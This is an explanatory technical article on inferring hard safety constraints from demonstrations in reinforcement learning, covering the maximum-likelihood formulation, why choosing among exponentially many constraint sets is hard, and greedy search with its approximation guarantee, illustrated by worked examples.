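# Inferring safety constraints from behaviour and searching over exponentially many constraint sets

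## Constraints, demonstrations and the maximum-likelihood question

Constraint inference is the problem of working out, from recordings of an agent's behaviour, which states and actions the agent treats as off limits. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a cartoon in which two bridges lead towards a goal and an agent earns more reward the sooner it arrives. The lower bridge is on the shorter route, but an expert takes the upper one because, in the real world, a lion occupies the lower bridge. The simulator in which a learner trains has no lion, so an agent that simply maximised reward there would learn to use the lower bridge, which would be dangerous in the real world. A learner that has seen the expert give up reward for no visible reason can infer that the lower bridge is off limits and avoid it without knowing about the lion.

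The inference works only because the learner already knows what the expert wanted. A traveller who cared about the view might take the upper bridge on any day, and the learner could then infer nothing about the lower one from the detour. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the field that studies such inferences, therefore usually takes the reward as known. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this assumption simplifies the problem because many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour, and fixing the reward leaves only the constraints to recover.

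### States, actions and what a constraint forbids

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$ (a state might be a cell on a grid, or a car's position and speed) and a set of actions $A$. For every state and action it specifies the probabilities of the next state, which depend on nothing earlier, and a reward. It also has a distribution over starting states. A policy specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory $\xi$, a sequence of states and actions, with total reward

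$$R(\xi) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, lets later rewards count for less. The environment is deterministic if each action in each state leads to exactly one next state. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory from an agent that the learner assumes to respect the unknown constraints.

The learner starts from a nominal model, a Markov decision process that has the reward but lacks the constraints to be inferred. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a generic model of cars, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road might have to stay below 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and below 4 m/s² because of the limits of its engine. Both the legal restriction and the physical one keep some state-action pairs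 from appearing in the data. A nominal model can also describe a familiar environment at an earlier date, in which case the inferred constraints describe what has changed since.

A constraint set $C \subseteq S \times A$ is a set of state-action pairs that the agent may never use. The simplest ones, called minimal constraints, forbid a single state, a single action wherever it occurs, or a single feature, which is a measurable property that state-action pairs can share. Unions of these form more complicated sets. To impose $C$ on the nominal model, the learner removes the forbidden actions from each state. If a state has no actions left, an agent that reaches it is stuck, so in a deterministic environment the learner must also remove every action that leads there. This may leave other states without actions, so the learner repeats the step until nothing more changes.

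All of this describes a hard constraint, one that the agent may never violate. A soft constraint limits expected cost instead. With a cost function $c(s,a) \geq 0$ and a budget $\alpha$, the agent must keep

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \leq \alpha.$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, the agent may occasionally enter even a very high-cost state, provided it does so rarely enough to keep the average cost within budget. If $\alpha$ is zero, the constraint is hard, and any pair with a positive cost is forbidden. Much of the literature uses hard constraints. For instance, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) requires the demonstrator to satisfy the constraint with probability one at every time step.

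Inverse reinforcement learning, the older problem, seeks a reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal, without separate constraints. It could represent the lion as a penalty on the lower bridge. Unlike a prohibition, however, a penalty no longer deters the agent when the payoff is large enough. Liu and colleagues give a small example, here with one of its quantities filled in. The shortest path earns 10 and passes through a state that the expert avoids, while the second-shortest earns 9. A penalty of 1.5 on the avoided state lowers the shortest path to 8.5, so it explains the expert's choice as well as a prohibition would. But in an environment where the second path earns only 8, the agent with the penalty goes through the avoided state, while the agent with the prohibition stays out.

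Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general result that an inferred hard constraint still blocks any state-action pair that is off limits in both the old environment and the new one, whereas a change in rewards or dynamics can cancel a learned penalty. But their bound on the number of samples is higher for learning constraints than for learning penalties.

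Under soft constraints, learned rewards can fail even before they are transferred. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that, in some constrained environments, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return has at least one unsafe optimal policy. This is because a budget can require the best safe policy to randomise, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. The argument doesn't apply to hard constraints, since deleting actions leaves an ordinary Markov decision process.

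Engineers often cannot write down explicit constraints. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the safe gap between cars merging on a highway depends on speed, traffic and weather together. Recordings of drivers who kept a safe gap are much easier to get than a formula for it.

### A model of an agent that makes mistakes

The bridge story treats the expert as a perfect optimiser, so that every sacrifice of reward must have a cause. Earlier work that Scobee and Sastry build on reasons in this way: it finds trajectories that would have earned more than the demonstrated ones and concludes that a constraint must lie somewhere along them. That narrows down where the constraint could be, but offers no principled way to rank the remaining possibilities. It also sits awkwardly with real demonstrators, who dawdle and take wrong turnings. A probabilistic model of behaviour helps with both difficulties,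 and the usual choice comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a deterministic environment $M$, with a known starting state, the probability of a trajectory is

$$P_M(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\xi' \in \Xi_M} e^{\beta R(\xi')},$$

where $\Xi_M$ is the set of all trajectories that the environment allows, up to some maximum length. Any other trajectory has probability zero. The normalising sum $Z$, or partition function, adds up the weights of everything the agent could have done, so that the probabilities total one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and extra reward raises the probability exponentially.

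The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over trajectories would reproduce the same average behaviour, and the principle selects the most spread-out one, which adds no preference that the averages do not require. The appendix to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the same form by assuming only that a person's choices achieve a satisfactory expected reward. The most random distribution that meets this condition is exponential, and its rationality parameter $\beta$ increases as the expected reward gets closer to the best possible.

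To illustrate the effect of $\beta$ with invented numbers, suppose the only routes are the lower bridge, with a reward of $-2$ (two minutes of travel), the upper bridge, with $-4$, and a ford further upstream, with $-7$. At $\beta = 1$ the nominal model gives the lower bridge a probability of 0.876, the upper bridge 0.118 and the ford 0.006. At $\beta = 0$ the agent ignores reward and each route has probability one third. At $\beta = 5$ the upper bridge's probability falls to about 1 in 22,000. One sighting of an agent on the upper bridge is therefore weak evidence of a constraint if the agent is careless and very strong evidence if it is nearly perfect. Scobee and Sastry drop $\beta$ from their notation by folding it into the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. This makes it easy to miss that the learner has to know the scale of the rewards as well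 as which routes are better than which.

A known weakness of the model is that adding similar paths changes the probabilities of the others. An example in *LESS is More* (2020) starts with two equally good routes, one to the left and one to the right, each with probability 0.5. If the right-hand side instead contains three near-identical routes, all as good as the left-hand one, the model gives each of the four a probability of 0.25. The chance of going left therefore drops from 0.5 to 0.25, although nothing about the agent has changed. In constraint inference, having many similar paths through a region raises the probability that the nominal model gives to crossing it, so an agent that stays out may seem to provide stronger evidence of a constraint than it should. A finer grid can add such paths.

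*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the noisy-rational model is useful but argues that accurate inference about people needs richer models of bounded rationality. The same concern applies to inferring constraints. The noise in the formula depends only on reward, so a habit or mistaken belief that keeps someone off a good route will look like a prohibition.

### From likelihood to removed probability mass

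The learner has a set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ independent demonstrations and wants the constraint set $C$ that best explains them. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $C$ given the demonstrations is proportional to the probability of the demonstrations given $C$, times the prior probability of $C$. Scobee and Sastry assume a uniform prior, so the most probable constraint set is also the one with the highest likelihood.

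Adding $C$ to the nominal model leaves every reward as it was and changes only which trajectories are possible. Write $\mathbb{1}^C(\xi)$ for an indicator that is 1 if $\xi$ avoids everything in $C$ and 0 otherwise. With $\beta$ folded into the reward, the likelihood is

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\mathbb{1}^C(\xi)\, e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi \in \Xi_M} e^{R(\xi)}\, \mathbb{1}^C(\xi).$$

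The constraint set enters in two places, the indicators and $Z(C)$. Take the indicators first. If $C$ rules out even one demonstration, one factor in the product is zero and so is the whole likelihood. Every such $C$ drops out. (The rule is unforgiving towards demonstrators who slip, a difficulty that soft constraints can ease.)

For every surviving set $C$, the indicators on the demonstrations all equal 1, so the numerators multiply to $\prod e^{R(\xi)}$. This product is the same for every surviving $C$ because the rewards and demonstrations are given. The likelihood therefore depends on $C$ only through the denominator, and it is highest where $Z(C)$ is smallest.

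What makes $Z(C)$ small? Let $\Xi_C^-$ be the trajectories that $C$ makes impossible. The nominal sum $Z$ consists of the weights of the trajectories that remain plus the weights of those in $\Xi_C^-$, so

$$Z(C) = Z - \sum_{\xi \in \Xi_C^-} e^{R(\xi)} = Z\,\bigl(1 - m(C)\bigr), \qquad m(C) = P_M(\Xi_C^-).$$

The quantity $m(C)$ is the probability mass removed: the share of behaviour expected under the nominal model that the constraint set would rule out. Substituting it into the likelihood gives, for any $C$ that spares the demonstrations,

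$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{P_M(\mathcal{D})}{\bigl(1 - m(C)\bigr)^N}.$$

The numerator does not involve $C$, and the fraction grows as $m(C)$ grows. The maximum-likelihood question has become

$$C^* = \arg\max_{C}\; m(C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{D} \cap \Xi_C^- = \emptyset,$$

or in words, remove as much probability mass as possible without ruling out any demonstration. Here $C$ ranges over whatever collection of sets the learner is willing to consider, which without restrictions means every subset of the state-action pairs.

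Suppose ten demonstrations all use the upper bridge, with $\beta = 1$.

| Routes that $C$ forbids | Mass removed | Probability of the upper bridge | Likelihood of ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ford | 0.006 | 0.119 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Lower bridge | 0.876 | 0.953 | 0.62 |
| Lower bridge and ford | 0.882 | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding the lower bridge multiplies the likelihood about a billionfold. Forbidding only the ford barely changes it, since an agent in a hurry would almost never go that way. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of state-action pairs in $C$, so forbidding one cell on the obvious route can remove more probability mass than forbidding a hundred in a corner that agents almost never visit.

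The demonstrations therefore affect the ranking only by ruling out candidates. If one of the ten agents had used the ford, every constraint set that blocks the ford would be ruled out, and the ranking would be the same if nine had used it. More demonstrations help because they cover more of the environment, which rules out more sets, and because they widen the gap in likelihood between the sets that remain.

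The formula is exact only for deterministic environments. Where actions have random outcomes, Scobee and Sastry use an approximation from Ziebart and colleagues, which assumes that the randomness has little effect on how the agent behaves. They note that a full treatment would instead need causal entropy, which accounts for the agent choosing each action before it knows how later chance events will turn out.

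The raw likelihood is also hard to compare across datasets, because it shrinks as demonstrations are added even when all of them are equally probable. Many papers therefore report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's distribution $Q$ lies from an observed distribution $P$ as the average of $\log (P/Q)$ over outcomes drawn from $P$. If $P$ is the observed frequencies of trajectories and $Q$ is the model's predictions under $C$, the divergence equals a constant minus the average log-likelihood per demonstration, so one falls as the other rises. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses the divergence and the log-likelihood interchangeably, though a factor of $N$ separates the divergence from the total log-likelihood.

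When every agent takes the upper bridge, the divergence is 2.13 under the nominal model and 0.05 once the lower bridge is forbidden, regardless of whether there are ten demonstrations or ten thousand. Forbidding the ford as well reduces the divergence to zero, although the only evidence against the ford is that no agent used it, and few would have used it even if it were allowed.

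## Why there are exponentially many candidate constraint sets

With three routes, a learner can list every candidate constraint set and compare their likelihoods. This soon becomes infeasible in larger environments. Each state-action pair is either in a constraint set or not, so each pair doubles the number of candidates. An environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions therefore has $2^{|S||A|}$ candidates.

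Scobee and Sastry test their method on a 9-by-9 grid in which the agent can step to any of eight neighbouring cells. This gives up to 648 state-action pairs and so about $10^{195}$ possible constraint sets. Excluding moves that would run off the edge leaves 544 pairs and about $6 \times 10^{163}$ sets. A learner that forbids only whole cells still has $2^{81}$ candidates, about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 77 million years.

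Many of these sets have the same effect. On a bridge one cell wide, forbidding the middle cell stops the same crossings as forbidding the whole bridge. But the number of sets with different effects can still be exponential, since each of $n$ parallel routes can be open or closed, which gives $2^n$ combinations.

### The trivial answer

A huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) points out that $m$ items have $2^m$ subsets, too many to try one by one, but that some objectives have enough structure for an algorithm to find the best or nearly best subset. The likelihood from the previous section has enough structure to make the unrestricted search trivial.

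Suppose that $C$ forbids no pair used in the demonstrations, and the learner adds another pair that none of them uses. Every trajectory that was impossible stays impossible, and others may become impossible too, so the probability mass removed, $m(C)$, rises or stays the same, and so does the likelihood. The same holds for each further unused pair. The learner can therefore maximise the likelihood by reading through the demonstrations once and forbidding every pair that does not occur in them. On the 9-by-9 grid, a single demonstration of twelve moves would lead it to forbid at least 636 of the 648 pairs.

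The problem remains when actions have random outcomes. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) consider constraints that cap the probability of an action landing the agent in a dangerous state. They show that lowering a cap never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations, as long as the demonstrations stay within the cap.

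The trivial answer fits the recordings very well but is useless as a safety constraint. An agent that obeyed it could only recombine recorded moves. It would have no legal move in a cell that no demonstrator visited, and it could not reach a new goal off the recorded paths. The answer also fails to distinguish the lion from the ford. Suppose the lower bridge is the only real constraint in the earlier example. Each agent then uses the ford with probability 0.047, so there is a 62 per cent chance that none of ten agents uses it. When none does, the maximum-likelihood set forbids the ford as well. Enough demonstrations would show that the ford is permitted, because agents eventually use every permitted route under the maximum entropy model. For a route much worse than the ford, this can take millions of demonstrations.

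### Limits and penalties on size

To get a meaningful answer, the learner has to want small sets. It can cap the number of constraints at some $k$, or it can charge for each one. Liu and colleagues write the version with a charge as

$$C^* = \arg\max_C \; \log m(C) - \alpha |C| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{D} \cap \Xi_C^- = \emptyset,$$

where $|C|$ is the size of the set and $\alpha$ sets the price. This amounts to a prior belief in small sets, though nothing in the demonstrations fixes its strength.

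The form of the penalty affects which constraints the learner infers. With ten demonstrations on the upper bridge, forbidding the lower bridge raises the log-likelihood by 20.8, and forbidding the ford as well adds only 0.49. If the learner subtracts a penalty of 1 per forbidden route from the log-likelihood, it forbids the lower bridge and leaves the ford open. But the gain from forbidding the ford grows by 0.049 with every demonstration that avoids it, so once there are 21 such demonstrations, the same learner forbids the ford too. The formula above doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. Forbidding the ford adds 0.0067 to $\log m(C)$ however many agents have avoided it, so a penalty of 1 always keeps it open. However, $\log m(C)$ is minus infinity for the empty set, so the formula returns at least one constraint whenever any is available, even for an agent that has none.

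The learner also has to choose whether to count minimal constraints or the state-action pairs they cover. Forbidding one diagonal move everywhere on the 9-by-9 grid is a single minimal constraint, but it covers up to 81 state-action pairs, while forbidding one cell covers at most eight. Scobee and Sastry suggest counting minimal constraints, so that the two count equally. A penalty per pair would be about ten times as large for the diagonal move as for the cell.

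Either way, the learner cannot simply forbid everything unobserved and must compare combinations of constraints. It has to compare combinations because, in practice, the constraints overlap in the probability mass they remove. For example, two cells on the lower bridge each remove nearly all of the bridge's traffic, so once the learner forbids one, forbidding the other removes almost no additional mass. If each constraint removed a separate share, the learner could sort the constraints by mass and take the top $k$.

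### Maximum coverage in disguise

Maximum coverage, a standard problem in computer science, isolates this difficulty. Feige's *Approximation Thresholds for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* defines the input as a collection of sets and a number $k$, and the task as choosing $k$ sets that together contain as many elements as possible. The problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the input size unless P = NP.

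Scobee and Sastry observe that constraint inference resembles maximum coverage. The trajectories are the elements, each weighted by its probability under the nominal model, and a minimal constraint covers the trajectories it makes impossible. Scobee and Sastry can therefore use the analysis of weighted coverage in Hochbaum and Pathria's *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k‐coverage* (1998), which includes a guarantee for greedy search. But the resemblance doesn't prove that constraint inference is hard, since an easy problem can be a special case of a hard one. To prove hardness, one has to show that any maximum coverage problem can be turned into a constraint inference problem.

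Given elements $1, \dots, n$, sets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ and a number $k$, we can build a deterministic environment with $n+1$ separate, equally rewarding routes from a start to a goal. Routes $1, \dots, n$ represent the elements with the same numbers. Route 0 represents no element, and the single demonstration follows it. Each set $S_i$ has a feature that marks a step on route $j$ exactly when $S_i$ contains $j$, and the learner may forbid at most $k$ features.

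Forbidding a feature closes every route that it marks. The nominal model gives each route probability $1/(n+1)$, so if $I$ is the collection of chosen features, the mass removed is

$$m(C_I) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{i \in I} S_i\right|}{n+1}.$$

So the features that remove the most mass are the sets that cover the most elements. The environment needs only $n+3$ states and is quick to build, so a fast exact algorithm for constraint inference would also solve maximum coverage quickly and exactly.

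For instance, let the sets be {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, with $k = 2$. Forbidding the features for {1, 2} and {3, 4} closes routes 1 to 4, leaving only the demonstrated route. This removes 4/5 of the mass and gives the demonstration a likelihood of 1. Forbidding the features for {1, 2} and {2, 3} leaves route 4 open, which removes 3/5 of the mass and gives a likelihood of 1/2.

The routes have to be separate. If all four elements lay along one corridor, forbidding any one feature would close it and remove every trajectory, and the mass would no longer measure how many elements are covered. A feature can mark several routes without joining them. If each set instead had its own cell, and route $j$ passed through the cells of all the sets that contain $j$, the routes would cross. An agent could then switch routes at a crossing, which would add trajectories that correspond to no element.

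The argument doesn't establish how hard the problem is for a learner that may forbid only single cells. Letting the learner forbid cells as well as features doesn't make the problem easier, because a cell on route $j$ closes only that route, and the feature for any set containing $j$ also closes it.

Approximation is also limited. Feige reports that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than a fraction $1 - 1/e$, about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage. *A Sharp Barrier of Consistent Submodular Maximization* (2026) restates the gap result behind this. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish instances in which some $k$ sets cover everything from instances in which no $k$ sets cover much more than 63 per cent. The difference is larger in likelihood than in mass. With 1,000 routes besides the demonstrated one, closing them all gives the demonstration probability 1,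 while closing 632 gives it probability 1 in 369. Each further demonstration multiplies the ratio between the two likelihoods by 369.

These are worst-case results, and they apply when $k$ can grow with the problem. When $k$ is only two or three, a learner can try every combination. The mass removed also has the property Bilmes calls submodularity, or diminishing returns, which means that adding a constraint to a set never removes more additional mass than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first. Such functions are hard to maximise exactly, but an approximate maximum is comparatively easy to find.

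### The cost of scoring one candidate

In the construction above, each route has a known probability and the learner can add up the ones it closes. An ordinary grid has too many trajectories for that. Twenty moves with eight choices each make up to $8^{20}$ of them, more than $10^{18}$. To find $Z(C)$, the learner needs a planning computation that works backwards from the end. If every trajectory lasts $T$ steps and rewards are not discounted, set $Z_T(s) = 1$ for every state and compute

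$$Z_t(s) = \sum_{a \,:\, (s,a) \notin C} e^{R(s,a)}\, Z_{t+1}(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the state to which $a$ leads. Each $Z_t(s)$ is the total weight of all the ways to continue from $s$, and the value at the start is $Z(C)$.

Scoring one candidate constraint set on the 9-by-9 grid with twenty steps takes about 13,000 elementary operations. A computer can do this quickly, but the learner has to repeat it for every candidate. At a billion operations a second, scoring all 25.6 million ways to forbid five cells would take under six minutes. Scoring every way to forbid ten cells would take about nine months, and for twenty cells it would take about two million years.

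*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) describes the alternative of simulating the nominal agent forwards and tracking the probability that it has violated the candidate constraint so far. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm does this for all minimal constraints in a single pass, counting a trajectory once even if it crosses the same cell repeatedly. McPherson and colleagues also cover all minimal constraints in one pass, but work backwards. Neither pass scores combinations of constraints. If 30 per cent of trajectories cross one cell and 20 per cent cross another, forbidding both cells removes between 30 and 50 per cent of trajectories, depending on how many cross both.

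If the states are continuous or the learner doesn't know the dynamics, it cannot run an exact pass and has to train a policy to see how an agent would behave under the candidate constraints. Anwar and colleagues call this step very time consuming. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) identify it as the main bottleneck of earlier methods, most of which optimise a new policy at every iteration.

### A grid small enough to count

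*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives an example in which every candidate can be tracked. On a 5-by-5 grid that allows diagonal moves, a demonstrator travels from a start to a goal by the shortest path that avoids a U-shaped unsafe region. The learner knows that the cost is path length and has to find the region. Each of the 25 cells could be safe or unsafe, so there are initially $2^{25}$, or 33,554,432, possible unsafe sets.

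As before, a demonstration rules out every set that contains a cell it visits. Chou and colleagues also use evidence from routes the demonstrator did not take. They list every route from the same start to the same goal that is shorter than the demonstration, and each of these routes must contain at least one unsafe cell.

| Safe demonstrations | Cells not yet visited | Sets left by the demonstrations alone | Sets left when shorter routes also count as unsafe |
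|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 18 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 12 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | 3 |

The demonstrations alone leave every unvisited cell undecided, so the counts in the third column are powers of two. The shorter routes reduce the final 256 sets to 3. The third and fourth demonstrations each divide both counts by four. Visiting two new cells accounts for all of that reduction, so the shorter routes from these last two demonstrations rule out nothing further.

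An unsafe route is more informative when it crosses fewer undecided cells. If it crosses five, it rules out only the sets that treat all five as safe, or 1 in 32. A shorter route that crosses just one undecided cell proves that cell is unsafe and halves the number of candidates. Chou and colleagues therefore look for shorter routes that depart from a demonstration in as few places as possible.

Demonstrations rule out sets that forbid too much, while shorter routes rule out sets that forbid too little. So no number of shorter routes can rule out the trivial answer, which forbids every unvisited cell, and it is one of the three sets left at the end. All three contain the same six cells, but they differ over two others, at least one of which must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues explain that no choice of start and goal produces a shorter route through only one of those two cells, so shorter routes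 cannot decide between the three sets.

This reasoning assumes a perfect optimiser, but it is still used. Zhang and colleagues learn a model of the local dynamics from the demonstrations and use it to generate nearby behaviour with higher reward. They treat this behaviour as synthetic examples of violations, so they don't have to collect unsafe data in the real environment.

### Four ways to avoid listing every set

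Counting the surviving constraint sets works for 25 cells but not for 81, so research on larger environments has taken four main approaches. Greedy search, used by Scobee and Sastry, repeatedly adds the minimal constraint that removes the most remaining probability mass, and stops when another would make little difference. Exact search, such as Chou and colleagues' integer program, considers only sets of a form chosen in advance and finds one that meets every stated condition. Anwar and colleagues train a constraint function, a neural network that takes any state-action pair and returns a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) keeps a probability distribution over constraint sets, so the learner can represent its uncertainty when several sets could explain the demonstrations.

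## Adding constraints one at a time by greedy search

Greedy search picks one constraint at a time in a short series of steps, rather than choosing among exponentially many constraint sets at once. Scobee and Sastry posted the method in 2019 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020.

Trying every way to forbid twenty cells on the 9-by-9 grid would take a computer about two million years. Greedy search needs only twenty rounds, and because each round scores all 81 cells together, the same computer finishes in about a fiftieth of a second.

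The method has advantages besides speed. It compares different kinds of constraint, such as a forbidden cell, a forbidden move and a forbidden type of terrain, by the mass they remove. It returns a short list in the order of selection, with a number beside each entry, which an engineer can read and dispute. It has no neural network to train and only one setting to choose. The greedy set always removes at least 63 per cent of the mass that the best set of the same size would remove. Feige showed that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction for every problem and every size of set, unless P = NP.

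### Scoring every minimal constraint in one pass

To choose a constraint, the learner needs to know what share of the nominal agent's trajectories touch each one. It first works out how the nominal agent behaves, using the backward computation from the previous section. There, $Z_t(s)$ was the total weight of all the ways to continue from state $s$ at time $t$. The probability of each action is the fraction of that weight that lies beyond it,

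$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{R(s,a)}\, Z_{t+1}(s')}{Z_t(s)},$$

where $s'$ is the state to which $a$ leads.

The learner then follows the agent forwards in time. For each state it keeps $D_t(s)$, the probability that the agent is in $s$ at time $t$. For each minimal constraint $C_i$ it also keeps $\Phi^i_t(s)$, the probability that the agent is in $s$ at time $t$ and has already touched $C_i$. These second numbers start at zero. When the agent takes an action that belongs to $C_i$, all the probability that moves with it now counts as having touched $C_i$. When the action doesn't belong to $C_i$, only the part that had touched it before still counts. The update is therefore

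$$\Phi^i_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{(s,a)\, \to\, s'} \pi_t(a \mid s) \times \begin{cases} D_t(s) & \text{if } (s,a) \in C_i \\ \Phi^i_t(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At the end of the horizon, the sum of $\Phi^i$ over all states is $m(C_i)$, the mass that $C_i$ would remove by itself.

Scobee and Sastry modify an algorithm by Ziebart and colleagues that computes the average number of times an agent meets each feature. That average can rank candidate constraints wrongly. Suppose 60 per cent of trajectories enter one cell and half of those stay there for a second step, while 70 per cent cross another cell once. The first cell has 0.9 visits per trajectory and the second only 0.7, but forbidding the second removes more probability mass. The modified algorithm counts each trajectory only once per cell, so it ranks the second cell higher.

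On their grid, the pass tracks 81 states, eight actions and three features: distance travelled and two terrain markings, green and blue. Every move adds distance, so a constraint on distance would forbid all movement. Any demonstration rules that constraint out, which leaves at most 91 candidates per round.

### The greedy loop and its stopping rule

The search starts with an empty constraint set, and each round has five steps:

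1. Impose the current constraint set on the nominal model and recompute the agent's policy.
2. Run the forward pass to find the share of trajectories that touch each remaining minimal constraint.
3. Discard every candidate that any demonstration touches.
4. Pick the candidate with the largest share.
5. Add it if doing so lowers the KL divergence by more than a chosen threshold. Otherwise stop, and return the set without it.

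Recomputing the policy in step 1 prevents the search from counting the same mass twice when constraints overlap.

If a candidate constraint would remove a share $q$ of the trajectories that the current model expects, adding it multiplies the probability of every demonstration by $1/(1-q)$, so the divergence falls by $-\log(1-q)$. The search stops when no candidate would lower the divergence by more than a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the value that Scobee and Sastry settled on, the search accepts a constraint only if it removes more than 9.5 per cent of the behaviour that the current model expects.

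In the bridge example, forbidding the lower bridge reduces the divergence by 2.08. Forbidding the ford afterwards would reduce it by only 0.049, so at a threshold of 0.1 the search stops and leaves the ford open, regardless of how many agents have avoided it. The search can return an empty set if no constraint reduces the divergence enough.

However, because the search ignores the number of demonstrations, it can add a constraint on too little evidence. After a single sighting of an agent on the upper bridge, it forbids the lower one and records a gain of 2.08, the same as after a thousand sightings. An unconstrained agent would take the upper bridge about 12 per cent of the time, so one sighting is hardly conclusive. More demonstrations protect against this kind of error only through step 3, when they touch permitted places and so remove them from the list of candidates.

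### How close greedy search comes to the best set

Let $\hat{C}_i$ be the greedy set after $i$ rounds, and let $C_i^*$ be the best set of $i$ minimal constraints, the one that removes the most mass without ruling out a demonstration. Scobee and Sastry proved that

$$m(\hat{C}_i) \;\geq\; \left(1 - \left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^{i}\right) m(C_i^*).$$

The guaranteed fraction is 1 for one constraint, 0.75 for two and 0.70 for three, and it falls towards $1 - 1/e$, about 0.63, as the number of constraints $i$ grows. Their proof treats the problem as maximum coverage and applies Hochbaum and Pathria's result. Bilmes gives a short, direct argument for any submodular function that is zero for the empty set and never falls as the set grows. The mass removed meets both conditions, and the argument is easy to follow in terms of trajectories.

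Fix a number $k$. Let $M$ be the mass that the best $k$ constraints remove together, and $m_i$ the mass that greedy search has removed after $i$ rounds. At least $M - m_i$ of what the best constraints remove is still in place. There are only $k$ of them, so one of them must remove at least a fraction $1/k$ of this remainder. Greedy search picks the constraint that removes the most new mass, so it does at least as well:

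$$m_{i+1} - m_i \;\geq\; \frac{M - m_i}{k}.$$

Every round therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the gap between the greedy set and the best one. After $k$ rounds, the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k M$, which is the bound.

The proof measures probability mass under the original nominal model, while the search measures it under a model that already contains the earlier constraints. In a deterministic environment, both models rank the candidates in the same order, because adding constraints removes some trajectories and scales up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor.

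The argument also applies if the search continues past $k$ rounds. Three greedy rounds always remove at least 87.5 per cent as much mass as the best pair of constraints, and six rounds remove at least 98 per cent as much. So a learner can make up for poor early choices by adding more constraints, though some of the added constraints may be false.

### Six routes and a false constraint

Suppose a demonstrator can choose among seven routes to a goal. The nominal model gives the demonstrated route a probability of 0.1 and each of the other six, numbered 1 to 6, a probability of 0.15. Gravel (feature A) is on routes 1, 2, 4 and 5. Private land (feature B) is on routes 1, 2 and 3. Marsh (feature C) is on routes 4, 5 and 6. The demonstrator may walk on gravel but must avoid private land and marsh, so every demonstration follows the only route with neither.

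Forbidding gravel closes four routes and removes 0.6 of the mass. Forbidding either private land or marsh closes three routes and removes 0.45, so greedy search starts with gravel. This leaves routes 3 and 6 besides the demonstrated one. Forbidding private land would close one of them, and forbidding marsh would close the other. The search breaks the tie by choosing private land, then adds marsh in the next round.

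| Round | Constraint added | Total mass removed | Probability of the demonstrated route | Fall in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0 | 0.1 | |
| 1 | A (gravel) | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 2 | B (private land) | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 3 | C (marsh) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 |

Forbidding only private land and marsh would also give the demonstrated route a probability of 1. Greedy search reaches the same probability with an extra constraint, because it never goes back to remove gravel. The extra constraint does no harm on these seven routes, since every gravel route also crosses private land or marsh. But in a town where a gravel road crossed permitted ground, the learner would avoid that road. The published algorithm has no final check for redundant constraints, which would catch the error here because dropping gravel leaves the demonstrated route's probability at 1.

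The bound holds throughout. After two rounds, the greedy set has removed 0.75 of the mass, which is 83 per cent of the 0.9 that the best pair would have removed and above the guaranteed 75 per cent. The likelihoods differ much more. The demonstrated route has a probability of 0.4 under the greedy pair and 1 under the best pair, so ten demonstrations are about 9,500 times as likely under the best pair.

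The bound also does not address whether a constraint is real. Greedy search chooses gravel in the first round, which is optimal because gravel removes more mass than any other single feature, but gravel is the only feature the demonstrator is free to use. An exact search for the best single constraint would also wrongly choose gravel.

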